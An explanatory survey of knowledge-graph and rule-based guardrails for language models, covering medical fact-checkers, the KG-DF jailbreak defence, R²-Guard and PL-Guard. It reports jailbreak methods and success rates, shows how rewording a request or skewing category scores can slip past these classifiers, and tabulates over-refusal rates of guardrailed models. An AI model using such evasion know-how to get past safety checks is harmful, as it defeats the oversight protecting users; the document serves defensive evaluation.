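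A correct statement about a new drug will therefore fail until someone adds the drug to the graph, and findings about rare diseases may never be added. Long answers make the problem worse. If one failed triple is enough to flag an answer, a check that wrongly rejects 10% of true triples will flag 41% of harmless answers that contain five true triples, assuming the errors are independent.

The graph can also contain claims that are no longer true. TechSpot notes that the medical literature still includes treatments that better ones have replaced, and BIOS was built from that literature. An answer recommending such a treatment could pass the check, and so could one that matches an entry an attacker planted.

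A gap in the graph can also make the software approve a false statement, if the statement is negative. Suppose the graph lacks the triple (Ardolin, treats, cluster headache) because the trial that proved it is too recent. The software will wrongly flag an answer recommending Ardolin for cluster headaches, but it will approve "Ardolin does not treat cluster headaches", because the positive triple is missing and the fourth step reverses the verdict.

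### Harmful answers that pass

An answer can also harm someone even if all its triples are true. "Take Ardolin for your migraine" yields (Ardolin, treats, migraine) whether the answer recommends one tablet or twenty, because a simple triple doesn't include the dose. It doesn't include anything about the patient either, so the check would also approve this advice for someone who takes Besperin.

Units cause a similar problem. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of HbA1c, a blood test for diabetes. Laboratories in the United States report it as a percentage, while those in Britain and the European Union use millimoles per mole. If a model converts the number wrongly, the error can reverse a treatment decision, even though the triple linking HbA1c to diabetes remains correct.

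Omissions are even harder to catch because they leave no triple to test. Artsi and colleagues describe a study of 100 emergency-department visits in which 47% of GPT-4's discharge summaries left out clinically relevant information. The missing details included a heart murmur and a cut that the doctor had found during the examination.

Another study they describe used real patients' medication lists. Three established clinical decision support systems together identified 280 clinically relevant potential drug interactions, while GPT-4 identified 80. A triple-by-triple check could approve every interaction in GPT-4's list without detecting that most were missing. To find the missing interactions, a program would have to look up those expected from the patient's medicines, whereas Alber and colleagues' check starts from what the model wrote.

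### Deleting what the graph does not support

Some systems edit the answer instead of flagging it. *Trustful LLMs* (Zhu and Mandivarapu, 2024) describes an algorithm for answering customers' questions about Microsoft products. For each question, the software retrieves relevant documents and database records, which it treats as correct. It extracts one set of triples from this material and another from the model's answer, and keeps no permanent graph of the field. If the subject of a triple in the answer does not appear in the retrieved material, the software deletes the whole sentence containing that triple. If the subject does appear, the software can keep the triple or replace the part that conflicts with the source.

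In one example, the model's answer listed GoDaddy and Oray as domain registrars that support everything Microsoft 365 needs. The algorithm removed GoDaddy, kept Oray and added three other companies from the source.

Zhu and Mandivarapu asked GPT-4 to rate how closely answers followed the source, on a scale from 1 to 5. For Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, the algorithm raised the average from 3.72 to 5.00. That result is almost guaranteed, since the algorithm removes or rewrites whatever it cannot trace to the source. The score does not account for true and useful sentences that the algorithm deleted, and the researchers acknowledge that material from outside the source "may not always be a hallucination".

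The closed world here is even smaller than in the medical check because it contains only what the software retrieved for one question. That limit is sensible for product prices, but in a medical answer the same rule could delete a correct warning about a side effect because the retrieved pages did not mention the drug, and the patient would have no way of knowing.

### Treating missing facts as unknown

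Later medical checkers were designed to avoid rejecting a claim merely because the graph lacked it. *Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents a system called FAITH, which labels a claim "unverifiable" and leaves it out of the score if it cannot match both of the claim's entities to the graph. This open-world approach keeps true claims about new drugs from lowering an answer's score, but it does the same for dangerous claims about unlisted drugs.

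For the remaining claims, FAITH finds the shortest path between the two entities and gives the claim a score from −1 to 1. The score depends partly on how similar the relations along the path are to the relation in the claim, so a link labelled "contraindication" should not support a claim that a drug treats a disease. Long paths and paths through very general entities count for less. Accepting indirect paths may help explain why Zhou and colleagues could use UMLS, which Alber and colleagues had found too sparse. Zhou and colleagues used the 2025 edition, with 3.4 million concepts and more than 23 million relationships.

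Twenty British clinicians rated answers to 16 medical questions, and FAITH's scores correlated with their ratings at 0.70, higher than any other automatic measure in the test. FAITH was weaker at identifying individual errors. The clinicians marked the most incorrect claim in each answer they considered flawed, and FAITH identified those claims with precision of 0.65 and recall of 0.59. In 83.6% of cases, the clinicians' choice was among FAITH's five lowest-scoring claims, which is a lenient standard for a short answer.

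Ji, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *MedRAGChecker*, give the graph a narrower role. Their system first uses trained models to estimate *p*, the probability that the passages retrieved for an answer support a given claim. It then calculates a graph score, *s*, between 0 and 1. The graph affects the result only when *p* is above 0.7 and *s* is below 0.3, meaning that the text strongly supports the claim and the graph strongly opposes it. In that case the system calculates a new probability, *P*, from

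logit(*P*) = *β* logit(*p*) + (1 − *β*) logit(*s*),

where logit(*x*) = ln(*x*/(1 − *x*)) and *β* sets the weight of the text against that of the graph. If either condition fails, or the graph does not cover the claim, *P* is simply *p*.

The paper's example is the claim that aspirin is safe for children with viral infections. The retrieved passages did not mention Reye's syndrome, a dangerous condition linked to aspirin in such children, so *p* was 0.93. The graph score was 0.05, and the combined probability fell to 0.18, so the system rejected the claim.

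Ji and colleagues also compared two graphs. The smaller one, built for finding new uses for existing drugs, covered 62.7% of the entity pairs in the claims, and the larger one, a collection of medical ontologies, covered 94.2%. The system labelled 29.2% of claims as contradicted when it used the text alone, 34.2% with the smaller graph and 25.2% with the larger one. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference to coverage, arguing that gaps in the smaller graph produced false contradictions.

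That explanation is plausible, but the comparison does not isolate coverage. The two graphs used different scoring methods, and only the larger one had the rule that limits when the graph can intervene. For one of the three models that wrote the answers, the smaller graph cut the share of contradicted claims from 20.7% to 10.4%.

The results by type of claim are more useful in practice. When the graph changed the text-based verdict, the change was correct for 72% of claims about drugs' side effects and 68% of claims about which diseases drugs treat. The graph made the verdict worse for 23% of general lifestyle claims, often because of a spurious link through a shared category. Neither Ji and colleagues nor Zhou and colleagues used answers from poisoned models, so their results do not replicate the 91.9% figure.

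## Warning a model with facts retrieved from a safety graph

The medical checkers act after a model has written its answer. Software can also consult a graph before the model starts writing and add what it finds to the prompt as a warning. *KG-DF* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a defence against jailbreaks that works this way. The defence doesn't need access to the model's weights, so developers can use it with models available only as online services, such as GPT-4.

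### Building the graph

KG-DF's graph has two parts. The safety part covers 16 categories of risky material, including child abuse, malware, economic harm and privacy violations. The general part covers 15 categories of ordinary knowledge, such as medicine, law, the arts and daily life. Each category has eight subcategories. Economic harm, for instance, includes financial fraud, false advertising and price manipulation.

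Liu and colleagues got the facts from GPT-3.5, which wrote 200 sentences for each category and then turned them into triples. Their prompt, however, specifies 200 sentences per subcategory, which would make the total about 50,000 sentences instead of 6,200. They report how evenly the material covers the subcategories, but not how many of the triples are true. Errors in the safety part may do little damage, since a warning only has to suggest that a request is dangerous. They matter more in the general part, which is supposed to make ordinary answers more accurate.

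Finally, an embedding model called Qwen3-Embedding-8B turned every triple into a list of numbers, as MedCPT did in the medical check.

### From request to warning

When a user sends a request, KG-DF takes it through five steps:

1. GPT-3.5 reads the request and picks out keywords that capture what the user wants.
2. The embedding model turns the keywords into a list of numbers, *u*.
3. The software compares *u* with the list for each triple in the graph, *v*, and finds the closest matches.
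4. It adds the best-matching triples to the prompt, labelled as a warning.
5. The protected model writes the warning out as a sentence, decides whether the request conflicts with it, and then answers or refuses.

The comparison in the third step uses cosine similarity:

cos θ = (*u* · *v*) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖)

The top line multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The bottom line divides by the lengths of the lists, so only their directions affect the score. The score is 1 if the lists point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

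Suppose someone asks how to tell whether an email from their bank is a scam, and the software converts the question's keywords to the list (0.8, 0.6, 0), using numbers made up for this example. If the triple (phishing, is a form of, fraud) has the list (0.6, 0.8, 0), its score is the dot product of the two lists, 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, because both have Euclidean length 1. A triple about interest rates with the list (0, 0.6, 0.8) scores 0.36. The software therefore attaches a fraud warning to a question from someone trying to avoid fraud.

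A person planning a scam could well get the same warning, because the score mainly reflects the subject of a request, and the two requests have the same subject. The score alone isn't a sensible basis for refusing, so KG-DF leaves the model to decide whether to refuse.

The formula also has no minimum score, so some triple always counts as the closest match, however poor, and the method needs no rule for missing facts. The general part of the graph may therefore also reduce false alarms, since a question about cooking can match a fact about cooking instead of the closest fact about poison. Liu and colleagues did not test the graph without its general part, so this effect is unknown.

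Matches can be loose. In their own example, a request about terrorists infiltrating a government agency retrieved a triple stating that instructions for hacking a corporate network are illegal. This triple would have been useless for the medical check, because it concerns a different act and a different target. It was good enough as a warning because it indicated that the request was related to crime.

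### Tests against jailbreaks

Liu and colleagues took harmful requests from the AdvBench collection and disguised them with three automated attacks. The first adds a computer-optimised string of characters to the request. The second starts from hand-written jailbreaks and searches through a branching tree of variations. The third rewrites the request repeatedly, usually for about 20 attempts. The researchers did not run the first attack on the two GPT models, presumably because it needs access to a model's internals.

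The test for false alarms was XSTest, a set of harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones. Each pair of figures in the table gives the attack success rate without KG-DF, then with it.

| Model | Added string | Tree search | Repeated rewriting | False alarms with KG-DF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 88% → 0% | 34% → 0% | 88% → 6% | 5% |
| Llama2-7B | 64% → 0% | 10% → 0% | 4% → 0% | 8% |
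| GPT-3.5 | not run | 19% → 1% | 63% → 2% | 3% |
| GPT-4 | not run | 20% → 0% | 34% → 0% | 4% |

These reductions are large, and they came with few needless refusals. However, every published rate is a whole percentage, which suggests about 100 attempts per test. If so, a reported rate of zero is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3%.

Some rival defences did as well or better on particular measures. RPO, which adds an optimised protective text to the prompt, stopped every attack on Vicuna-7B, including the repeated rewriting that got past KG-DF 6% of the time. But it flagged 11% of harmless requests, and its answer-quality score was 54%, compared with 88% for KG-DF. On a small DeepSeek model, RPO again stopped every attack while KG-DF let through 2% of the added-string attacks, but RPO's false-alarm rate was 28%. SmoothLLM, which makes random changes to the characters in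 a prompt, had fewer false alarms than KG-DF on the DeepSeek model, at 3% against 5%.

KG-DF also improved answer quality over the undefended models, from 76% to 88% for Vicuna-7B and from 82% to 89% for GPT-4. Liu and colleagues credit the general knowledge in the graph. They may be right, but they measured quality on XSTest, which is designed to detect exaggerated caution, so the scores are weak evidence about everyday questions. They used a user study and an LLM judge (a language model that grades another model's output) for all three measures.

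On the added-string attack, the defence averaged 7.1 seconds per prompt, compared with 2.5 seconds for a fixed safety reminder. The extra model calls cost about a hundredth of a cent.

### Where the protection comes from

Liu and colleagues tried three ways of presenting a retrieved triple to the model:

| What the model received | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| The warning triple and the request | 13% |
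| The warning as a full sentence, followed by the request | 11% |
| The warning triple and the request, with an instruction to state the warning and judge the request before answering | 0% |

An instruction to think about the warning before answering brought the rate down from 13% to 0%. The retrieved fact was the same in each case, and the instruction contained nothing from the graph.

It is harder to tell how much the bare warning achieved, because the paper does not clearly identify the model and attack behind these figures. They seem unlikely to come from the repeated rewriting attack on Vicuna-7B, where the complete system scored 6% rather than 0%. In the tests where the complete system did score 0%, the attack success rate without any defense ranged from 4% to 88%. The bare warning stopped most attacks if that rate was 88%, but it led to more successful attacks if the rate was 4%.

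Another experiment varied the method of finding keywords. TF-IDF, a formula that favours words frequent in one text but rare in others, gave an attack success rate of 9%. Named-entity recognition, which looks for the names of people, places and organisations, gave 6%. GPT-3.5 gave 0%, and two smaller language models gave 2% and 3%. GPT-4 rated the relevance of the keywords to the original request at 37% for TF-IDF, 67% for named-entity recognition and 88% for GPT-3.5.

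Attacks therefore succeeded less often when the keywords were better, which is some evidence that the retrieved content matters. But the TF-IDF keywords mostly did not capture what the request was about, and the defence still failed only 9% of the time, which suggests that the content need not be very accurate. The number of keywords hardly mattered. On Vicuna-7B under repeated rewriting, the attack success rate stayed at 5% or 6% whether the software used one keyword or four.

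Liu and colleagues did not run the most informative experiment, which would tell a model to judge the request first without giving it anything from the graph. Their closest comparison is Self-Reminder, a fixed instruction to follow safety guidelines, which involves neither a graph nor a separate judging step. On GPT-4, Self-Reminder alone cut the success rate of tree search from 20% to 2% and of repeated rewriting from 34% to 4%. KG-DF brought both to zero, so the graph and the judging step together accounted for only the last few percentage points. They made more difference on the weaker Vicuna-7B, where repeated rewriting succeeded 18% of the time against Self-Reminder and 6% against KG-DF. Separating their effects would require repeating the test with the same judging instruction, but replacing the retrieved facts with a fixed warning such as "this request may be illegal" or a triple chosen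 at random.

### Who makes the decision

KG-DF is an advisory guardrail. GPT-3.5 grounds the prompt by choosing the keywords, and the protected model judges the request. If a jailbreak leads that model to treat the warning as inapplicable, no other software blocks the answer.

The triples do not contain a prohibition either. In the drug example, a rule made the software block a proposal if two medicines clashed. KG-DF's graph might record that hacking is illegal, but that doesn't mean a model must refuse to discuss it, and a lawyer or security engineer might have good reason to ask. Whether the model goes from "this is illegal" to "I should refuse" depends on what it learned in training. Much of KG-DF's success probably comes from prompting the model to apply that training at a useful moment.

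The published tests also omit the attacks and competing defences that matter most to someone choosing a defence today. They used only existing attacks, none of them adaptive, and the four competing defences did not include a trained classifier. The models tested, Vicuna-7B, Llama2-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, all date from 2023. A warning can add little when a model already resists old attacks without help, as Llama2-7B did against repeated rewriting 96% of the time.

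*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) found that even strong recent models apply written rules unreliably, though a newer model might still be a better judge than an older one. The models read 1,000 conversations between a user and a chatbot, each with a safety policy, and had to name the rules that the conversation had broken. GPT-5.5 named exactly the right set in 54.0% of cases when each rule stood alone, 35.3% when exceptions and conditions linked the rules, and 12.9% when the policies used invented concepts that the model could not have seen in training.

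This task is much harder than KG-DF's. The policies contained 16 to 33 rules on average, and a typical conversation broke about six of them. A model that missed one of those rules failed the case, even if it recognised the conversation as unsafe. A model protected by KG-DF only has to make one decision about a short warning.

Zhang and colleagues found that models often matched words in the conversation with words in a rule without checking whether the rule applied. GPT-5.5 sometimes treated a prohibited claim as the chatbot's own view even though the chatbot had quoted or denied it. KG-DF may make this error more likely because it picks warnings that resemble the request. Models also applied exceptions too readily, relying on one phrase that seemed to fit and overlooking context that ruled the exception out. A jailbreak could exploit this weakness by supplying a respectable-sounding excuse.

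Dividing the task helped in one of the three settings. When GPT-5.5 judged linked rules one at a time, with the relevant parts of the policy already arranged, its exact score rose from 35.3% to 51.5%. For standalone rules the score fell from 54.0% to 47.8%, and for invented concepts it barely changed.

### Graphs as decision frameworks

A graph can also set out the decision itself, so that the model works through a series of smaller questions. Sudjianto's 2025 tutorial, *Knowledge Graph as Guardrails*, proposes this for banks that need to recognise complaints in customers' messages. Customers often complain indirectly, and banking rules require "conceptual soundness", meaning roughly that a bank can justify how a model reaches its results as well as its accuracy. The tutorial applies the graph to a ready-made language model, with no further training.

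Its method breaks the decision into parts, states the rules, validates each part separately and keeps a record of how the model reached its classification. For example, a customer might write, "This is the third time I've asked about the fee." The graph might link repeated contact to an unresolved problem, and an unresolved problem to a complaint. The model would then decide whether the message describes repeated contact and whether the problem is still open, and a reviewer could see which answer was wrong.

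This gives an auditor more to examine than KG-DF's single warning does. But Sudjianto's tutorial presents a methodology, and its abstract reports no accuracy figures, comparison with an ordinary prompt, or attacks. The threat is also different, since a customer who complains politely is not trying to deceive the classifier. If the model answers one of the smaller questions wrongly, the record will show the error clearly, but someone has to read the record to catch it.

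Baldwin and Ghanavati (2026) tested a related design for policy compliance in *Knowledge Graph Representations for LLM-Based Policy Compliance Reasoning*. They built graphs from the EU AI Act and two other sets of guidance on AI risk, then retrieved parts of these graphs to help five models answer 42 questions, some of which asked whether a piece of code complied with a rule. An LLM judge scored the answers from 1 to 5, and the graphs raised every model's average by 0.17 to 0.55 points. In one case, GPT-5-mini without a graph called the code partially compliant, but with the graph it answered "Yes" and quoted the relevant articles.

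The prompts with graph triples also included passages from the original policies, while the other prompts had neither, so the improvement could have come from the passages as much as from the triples. The smallest model, with 3 billion parameters, improved on simple lookups but did worse on questions that required several steps. On questions where models had to explore the graph themselves, the smallest model found an average of 0.5 useful entries, compared with 5.9 for GPT-5-mini.

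Baldwin and Ghanavati also compared a formal ontology of AI risk with categories that the models created as they read. For three of the five models, the created categories did as well as the ontology or better. A strict ontology lets a program draw reliable inferences, but these categories were used by language models, for which an informative label can be enough.

*How Can LLMs and Knowledge Graphs Contribute to Robot Safety?* (Althobaiti, Ayala and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to testing a guardrail. In its simulated system, one model turns a user's spoken-style command into code for a drone, and a second model labels the code safe or unsafe. The researchers wrote Australian drone rules as triples, such as (Drone, must not fly higher than, 120 metres), and turned these into sentences for the second model's prompt. The software runs the code only if the label is "safe", so the first model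 cannot override the label, but nothing forces the second model to follow the rules when it chooses one.

They tested it on 40 safe and 40 unsafe pieces of code. Without the rules, GPT-4o caught 4 of the unsafe pieces and wrongly flagged 8 safe ones. With the rules in its prompt, it caught 16 and flagged no safe ones, and its overall accuracy rose from 45% to 70%. The prompt also contained examples of unsafe code, so the rules may not account for all of the improvement.

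Even with this help, the system would have let the drone carry out 24 of the 40 unsafe commands. Althobaiti and colleagues found that GPT-4o judged altitude perfectly once it had the rules, but could not recognise flights that came too close to a crowd, even though its prompt stated the minimum distance of 30 metres. A conventional program, given where the drone was heading and where the people were, could calculate that distance and check it against the minimum.

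## Applying logical rules to harm categories

The drone test suggests leaving judgments of meaning to a model and giving the rules to an ordinary program. Two guardrails for harmful text, R²-Guard and PL-Guard, work this way. A model makes narrow judgments about a text, such as whether it concerns self-harm, and a program applies written rules to those judgments. Each guardrail uses a rule base, a short list of statements about which judgments lead to which verdict, rather than searching a large graph of facts. Like a graph check, both separate grounding from reasoning, and their tests show what explicit rules can achieve when the grounding is uncertain.

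In the drug example, a triple was either in the graph or missing from it. There is no such entry for "this request is harmful," so both systems give each judgment a probability and apply the rules to those probabilities.

### Weighted rules in R²-Guard

*R2-Guard* (Kang and Li, 2024) introduced the older of the two systems. The conference version (Kang and Li, 2025) added more classifiers and competing methods, so some results differ between versions.

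R²-Guard starts with existing classifiers, which estimate the probability that a text falls into each harm category. The 2025 version lists 52 rules about these categories. Thirty-five are direct rules, one for each category, such as "self-harm implies unsafe". The other 17 are indirect rules that relate one category to another, such as "self-harm intent implies self-harm". Each rule has a weight that sets the penalty for breaking it.

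A probabilistic graphical model, a standard tool for calculating with uncertain statements that depend on one another, combines the scores with the rules. The simpler of the two kinds that Kang and Li used is a Markov logic network. It considers every possible world, meaning every way of marking the categories and the verdict "unsafe" as true or false. Each world μ gets a value:

*F*(μ) = ∏ᵢ [*p*ᵢμᵢ + (1 − *p*ᵢ)(1 − μᵢ)] × exp(Σⱼ *w*ⱼ*s*ⱼ(μ))

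Here *p*ᵢ is the classifiers' probability for statement *i*, and μᵢ is 1 if the statement is true in that world and 0 if it is false. The weight of rule *j* is *w*ⱼ, and *s*ⱼ(μ) is 1 if the world satisfies the rule and 0 if it doesn't. The product measures how well the world fits the classifiers' scores, and the exponential measures how well it fits the rules. The final score is

*P*(unsafe) = (sum of *F* over worlds where "unsafe" is true) / (sum of *F* over all worlds).

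Suppose the classifiers give a text 0.4 for self-harm, 0.4 for self-harm intent and 0.4 for "unsafe" overall. Two direct rules link the categories to "unsafe", each with a weight of about 2.3. Since *e* to the power 2.3 is about 10, breaking one rule divides a world's value by about 10. The table leaves out a constant factor shared by all the values, because it cancels in the division.

| Categories that are true | Value if unsafe | Value if not unsafe |
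|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.144 | 0.216 |
| Self-harm only | 0.096 | 0.0144 |
| Self-harm intent only | 0.096 | 0.0144 |
| Both | 0.064 | 0.00096 |
| Total | 0.400 | 0.246 |

The result is 0.400 / (0.400 + 0.246), or 0.62. At a threshold of 0.5, none of the three scores would have triggered a flag alone, but the combined result does. Kang and Li illustrate the same effect with a passage about a distressed woman who wants to hurt herself. The classifiers scored it no higher than 0.48, and the rules raised the result to 0.63.

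Direct rules can only raise the overall score, because only "not unsafe" worlds can break them, but indirect rules can lower it. Adding "self-harm intent implies self-harm" to the example, with the same weight, lowers the result to 0.57, because the rule gives less weight to worlds with intent but no self-harm.

The number of worlds doubles with every category, so Kang and Li also built a faster version, a probabilistic circuit, which groups related categories and works through the groups in turn. It cut the average reasoning time from 0.112 to 0.006 seconds, with the same accuracy. To set the rule weights, the researchers generated random category scores, labelled each set unsafe if any score exceeded 0.5, and fitted the weights to those labels, without using any real text. On one benchmark, giving every rule the same weight did about as well, provided the weight was at least 5.

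Some of the 52 rules are debatable. Under one rule, a text that expresses self-harm intent does not count as self-harm instructions, yet a person in crisis might state that intent and ask for a method in the same message. Under another, criminal planning implies violence, although planning tax fraud involves none.

All 17 indirect rules relate categories within the same classifier, so no rule links OpenAI's "self-harm" category to Llama Guard's, though both describe the same thing. The formula therefore treats two classifiers' outputs on the same question as separate pieces of evidence.

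### R²-Guard and Llama Guard on ordinary prompts

Kang and Li mainly compared their method with Llama Guard, a language model that Meta trained to label text as safe or unsafe. They used six benchmarks, including their own TwinSafety, which consists of pairs of similar sentences with different meanings. In one pair, the first sentence is about a woman who kills two birds with one stone by listening to lectures while jogging, and the other is about a woman who kills a bird with a stone for fun.

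Their measure was AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. A lower threshold catches more harmful texts but usually makes more of the flags wrong, and AUPRC summarises precision across all thresholds. A perfect ranking of harmful above harmless texts scores 1. These are the 2025 figures, with the faster version of R²-Guard:

| Benchmark | Llama Guard | Highest score from several classifiers | R²-Guard |
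|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Mod | 0.788 | 0.863 | 0.927 |
| ToxicChat | 0.698 | 0.887 | 0.910 |
| XSTest | 0.765 | 0.895 | 0.916 |
| Overkill | 0.855 | 0.915 | 0.933 |
| BeaverTails | 0.789 | 0.795 | 0.825 |
| TwinSafety | 0.737 | 0.642 | 0.780 |
| Average | 0.772 | 0.833 | 0.882 |

R²-Guard's average was 0.869 in the 2024 version, and Llama Guard's was the same in the 2024 and 2025 versions. R²-Guard's lead on ToxicChat is given as 30.2% in the 2024 abstract and 30.4% in the 2025 abstract. Both are relative gains, and the 2025 figure is a rise from 0.698 to 0.910.

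The middle column is a better baseline for judging the rules than Llama Guard, because it takes the highest score from the same set of classifiers that R²-Guard uses as inputs and applies no rules. Llama Guard is only one of those several classifiers. Of R²-Guard's average lead of 0.110 over Llama Guard, the additional classifiers account for 0.061 and the rules for 0.049.

Most of the improvement from the rules depends on the indirect ones. Direct rules alone raised the average only from 0.833 to 0.841, and adding the indirect rules raised it to 0.882. The two-category example suggests that the indirect rules help because they give less weight to cases where a classifier flags a narrow category without its parent category, which are more likely to be mistakes.

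### R²-Guard and Llama Guard on jailbreaks

To test jailbreaks, Kang and Li disguised harmful AdvBench requests with five kinds of added string and with AutoDAN, an attack that generates new jailbreaks from existing ones. They then measured the share of these prompts that each system flagged at a threshold of 0.5. R²-Guard flagged 98.7% on average and Llama Guard 61.9%. Both versions report these figures and describe the gap as 59.5%, which is again a relative gain. The difference is about 37 percentage points.

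An appendix adds two attacks that reword the whole request, repeated rewriting and tree search, which were also used to test KG-DF. R²-Guard's detection rate fell to 58.1% for repeated rewriting and 37.5% for tree search, compared with 49.1% and 10.1% for Llama Guard. Over all eight attacks, R²-Guard averaged 86.0% and Llama Guard 53.8%. Kang and Li point out that rewriting can make a request less harmful, for instance by changing a gun to a water gun, so some of the unflagged prompts may not have needed flagging.

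The test contained only harmful prompts, so it could not measure false alarms. This matters for R²-Guard because its direct rules push scores upwards. With weights near the average that Kang and Li obtained, a text with an overall score of 0.30 and only 0.05 in each of the 35 categories would end up at 0.72 from the direct rules alone. The indirect rules would bring that down somewhat. A threshold of 0.5 therefore means something different for R²-Guard than for Llama Guard, and a fair comparison would set each system's threshold to give the same false-alarm rate on harmless prompts. The AUPRC results avoid this problem, but they don't include jailbreaks.

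Kang and Li write that R²-Guard's unsafety detection rate (UDR) under the rewriting attacks "remains much higher than UDRs of other models". This was already an overstatement for repeated rewriting in 2024, when the plain combination of classifiers reached 55.7%, and it is wrong for the 2025 table, where a classifier called Aegis flagged 83.3%. The 2025 version lists Aegis among the classifiers in that combination. A combination that takes the highest score should flag at least as much as any of its members, so the jailbreak figures probably come from the 2024 set-up, which did not include Aegis.

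One of the added strings came close to an adaptive attack, because Kang and Li optimised it against a small model they had trained to imitate R²-Guard. R²-Guard still flagged 97.3% of the prompts containing it. They attribute this robustness to the rules, arguing that an attacker must lower the overall score while keeping the category scores consistent with one another.

However, inconsistent category scores do not always raise R²-Guard's overall unsafety score. In the two-category example, suppose an attack lowers the self-harm score to 0.05 but leaves self-harm intent at 0.9. The direct rules give an overall score of 0.79. Adding the indirect rule reduces it to 0.60, so the inconsistency helps the attacker. Other combinations of rules may behave differently.

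### True-or-false questions in PL-Guard

Chatterji, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PL-Guard*, use a language model in place of the harm classifiers. Their rules refer to predicates, statements that are true or false of a request and a draft answer. One predicate, for example, is that the request asks for practical help with fraud, theft or avoiding the police. Another is that the answer explains how to avoid detection. The system handles each request in six steps:

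1. The protected model writes a draft answer.
2. For each predicate, a language model reads the request, the draft and a description of the predicate. The software notes the probability that the model's next token would be "True" and the probability that it would be "False".
3. The software converts these into a single probability for the predicate.
4. ProbLog, a programming language for rules with uncertain facts, calculates a probability for each rule.
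5. If the strongest rule about unsafe answers exceeds 0.5, the software recommends refusing or rewriting. Otherwise, if the strongest rule about needless refusals exceeds 0.5, it recommends a helpful answer. If neither does, it recommends keeping the draft.
6. The protected model produces the final answer, guided by the recommendation.

The third step uses this formula, where *q*T and *q*F are the model's probabilities for "True" and "False":

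*p* = *q*T / (*q*T + *q*F)

If the model gives "True" a probability of 0.54 and "False" 0.06, *p* is 0.54/0.60, or 0.90. The other 0.40 belongs to tokens that are not in the formula. Probabilities of 0.009 and 0.001 would also give 0.90, even though the model would almost certainly reply with something else.

Chatterji and colleagues warn that these scores are uncalibrated. If they were calibrated, about nine in ten predicates scored 0.90 would be true, but nobody has shown this.

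The rules are short. One labels an answer unsafe if the request seeks help with cyber abuse and the answer gives steps for it. Another labels a refusal needless if the request uses a violent phrase figuratively.

PL-Guard, as tested, is still advisory. The protected model writes the final answer, and Chatterji and colleagues note that it may ignore PL-Guard's recommendation or follow only part of it. No later step checks the answer. A developer could make the guardrail binding by having the software replace a failed draft with a fixed refusal.

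### PL-Guard and an LLM judge

Chatterji and colleagues tested the system on *XSTest* (2023), which contains 250 safe prompts that look dangerous and 200 unsafe ones. They compared it with policy prompting, which puts the written policy in the prompt, and with an LLM judge, which checks the draft against the policy and sends the protected model a verdict with reasons for a rewrite. All the systems used Phi-3-medium, a Microsoft model with 14 billion parameters, which wrote the drafts, answered the questions about predicates and produced the final answers.

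| System | Unsafe compliance | Over-refusal | Seconds per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 22.0% | 2.0% | 12.3 |
| Policy prompting | 0.0% | 33.2% | 14.8 |
| LLM judge | 6.0% | 5.2% | 33.4 |
| PL-Guard | 0.5% | 14.4% | 30.4 |

Unsafe compliance is the share of unsafe prompts that received usable harmful guidance. Over-refusal is the share of safe prompts that the system refused or needlessly limited. PL-Guard gave one unsafe answer and refused 36 safe questions, while the LLM judge's system gave 12 unsafe answers and refused 13 safe questions.

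Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on the use. As with the medical check, false alarms would matter more in ordinary use, because harmful requests are rarer there than in the test. But XSTest's safe questions are deliberately written to look harmful, so a guardrail would probably refuse a smaller share of everyday safe questions. Chatterji and colleagues consider unsafe compliance the more serious failure and describe PL-Guard as favouring safety. They do not claim that it performs better than the judge overall.

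A second language model, from the Qwen family, graded the answers, and its labels may contain errors. As a rough check, the researchers also searched the answers for stock refusal phrases. This method gave very different rates but the same pattern. PL-Guard had 0.0% unsafe compliance and 34.0% over-refusal, compared with 38.5% and 15.2% for the judge.

The comparison changes several things at once, and any of them could explain the difference. The judge gives a written answer to one broad question, while PL-Guard uses many narrow questions, takes probabilities instead of text, applies explicit rules and has a different rewriting prompt. An experiment could isolate the effect of the rules by giving the same predicate probabilities to a language model and having it produce the verdict.

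### From 4 to 24 predicates

A second experiment gives some indication of how much the detail of the rules matters. Chatterji and colleagues wrote four versions of the policy with help from GPT-5.5 and checked them by hand.

| Number of predicates | Unsafe compliance | Over-refusal | Seconds per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0% | 16.4% | 25.9 |
| 8 | 1.5% | 16.0% | 25.7 |
| 16 | 0.5% | 14.4% | 30.4 |
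| 24 | 0.5% | 14.4% | 32.5 |

The smallest version has one rule for unsafe answers and one for needless refusals. The first applies only when the request is harmful and the draft contains harmful instructions. This version gave four unsafe answers, a third as many as the judge's system. Most of PL-Guard's advantage on unsafe prompts appears with almost no logic, and probably comes from asking narrow questions and comparing the scores with a threshold. Going from 4 to 16 predicates prevented three more unsafe answers and five needless refusals. Adding another eight changed neither rate.

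These gains are small enough to be partly luck. One failure in 200 is compatible with a true rate of almost 3%. The researchers also wrote the policies for XSTest, with predicates for figurative language and other features of its questions. They then chose the 16-predicate version as their main system based on results on the same prompts. The failure rate on new prompts would probably be higher than 0.5%.

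### How a score crosses the threshold

An invented example shows what happens when grounding shifts. A rule blocks an answer if the request seeks help with fraud and the draft gives usable steps. The model scores the first predicate at 0.9 and the second at 0.8. ProbLog treats them as independent and multiplies them:

0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72

This exceeds 0.5, so the software blocks the answer. Now the user words the same request differently, and the score for fraud drops to 0.55. The draft is equally harmful, but the calculation becomes

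0.55 × 0.8 = 0.44

and the answer passes. The rule is unchanged, and ProbLog has applied it correctly both times. The model still considers fraud more likely than not, and it considers usable steps very likely, yet the product of the two falls short.

Multiplying scores also makes detailed rules harder to trigger. If every condition scores 0.8, a rule with two conditions scores 0.64, one with three scores 0.51, and one with four scores 0.41. A policy writer who adds a condition to reduce false alarms also gives an attacker another score to lower.

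Multiplying the scores also assumes that the two predicates are independent. Harmful requests and harmful answers tend to occur together, so the true probability that both predicates hold is usually higher than the product. With scores of 0.55 and 0.8, it could be anywhere from 0.35 to 0.55, depending on how closely the two are related. Even if both scores are accurate, the true probability could therefore fall on either side of a 0.5 threshold, which leaves the correct verdict uncertain.

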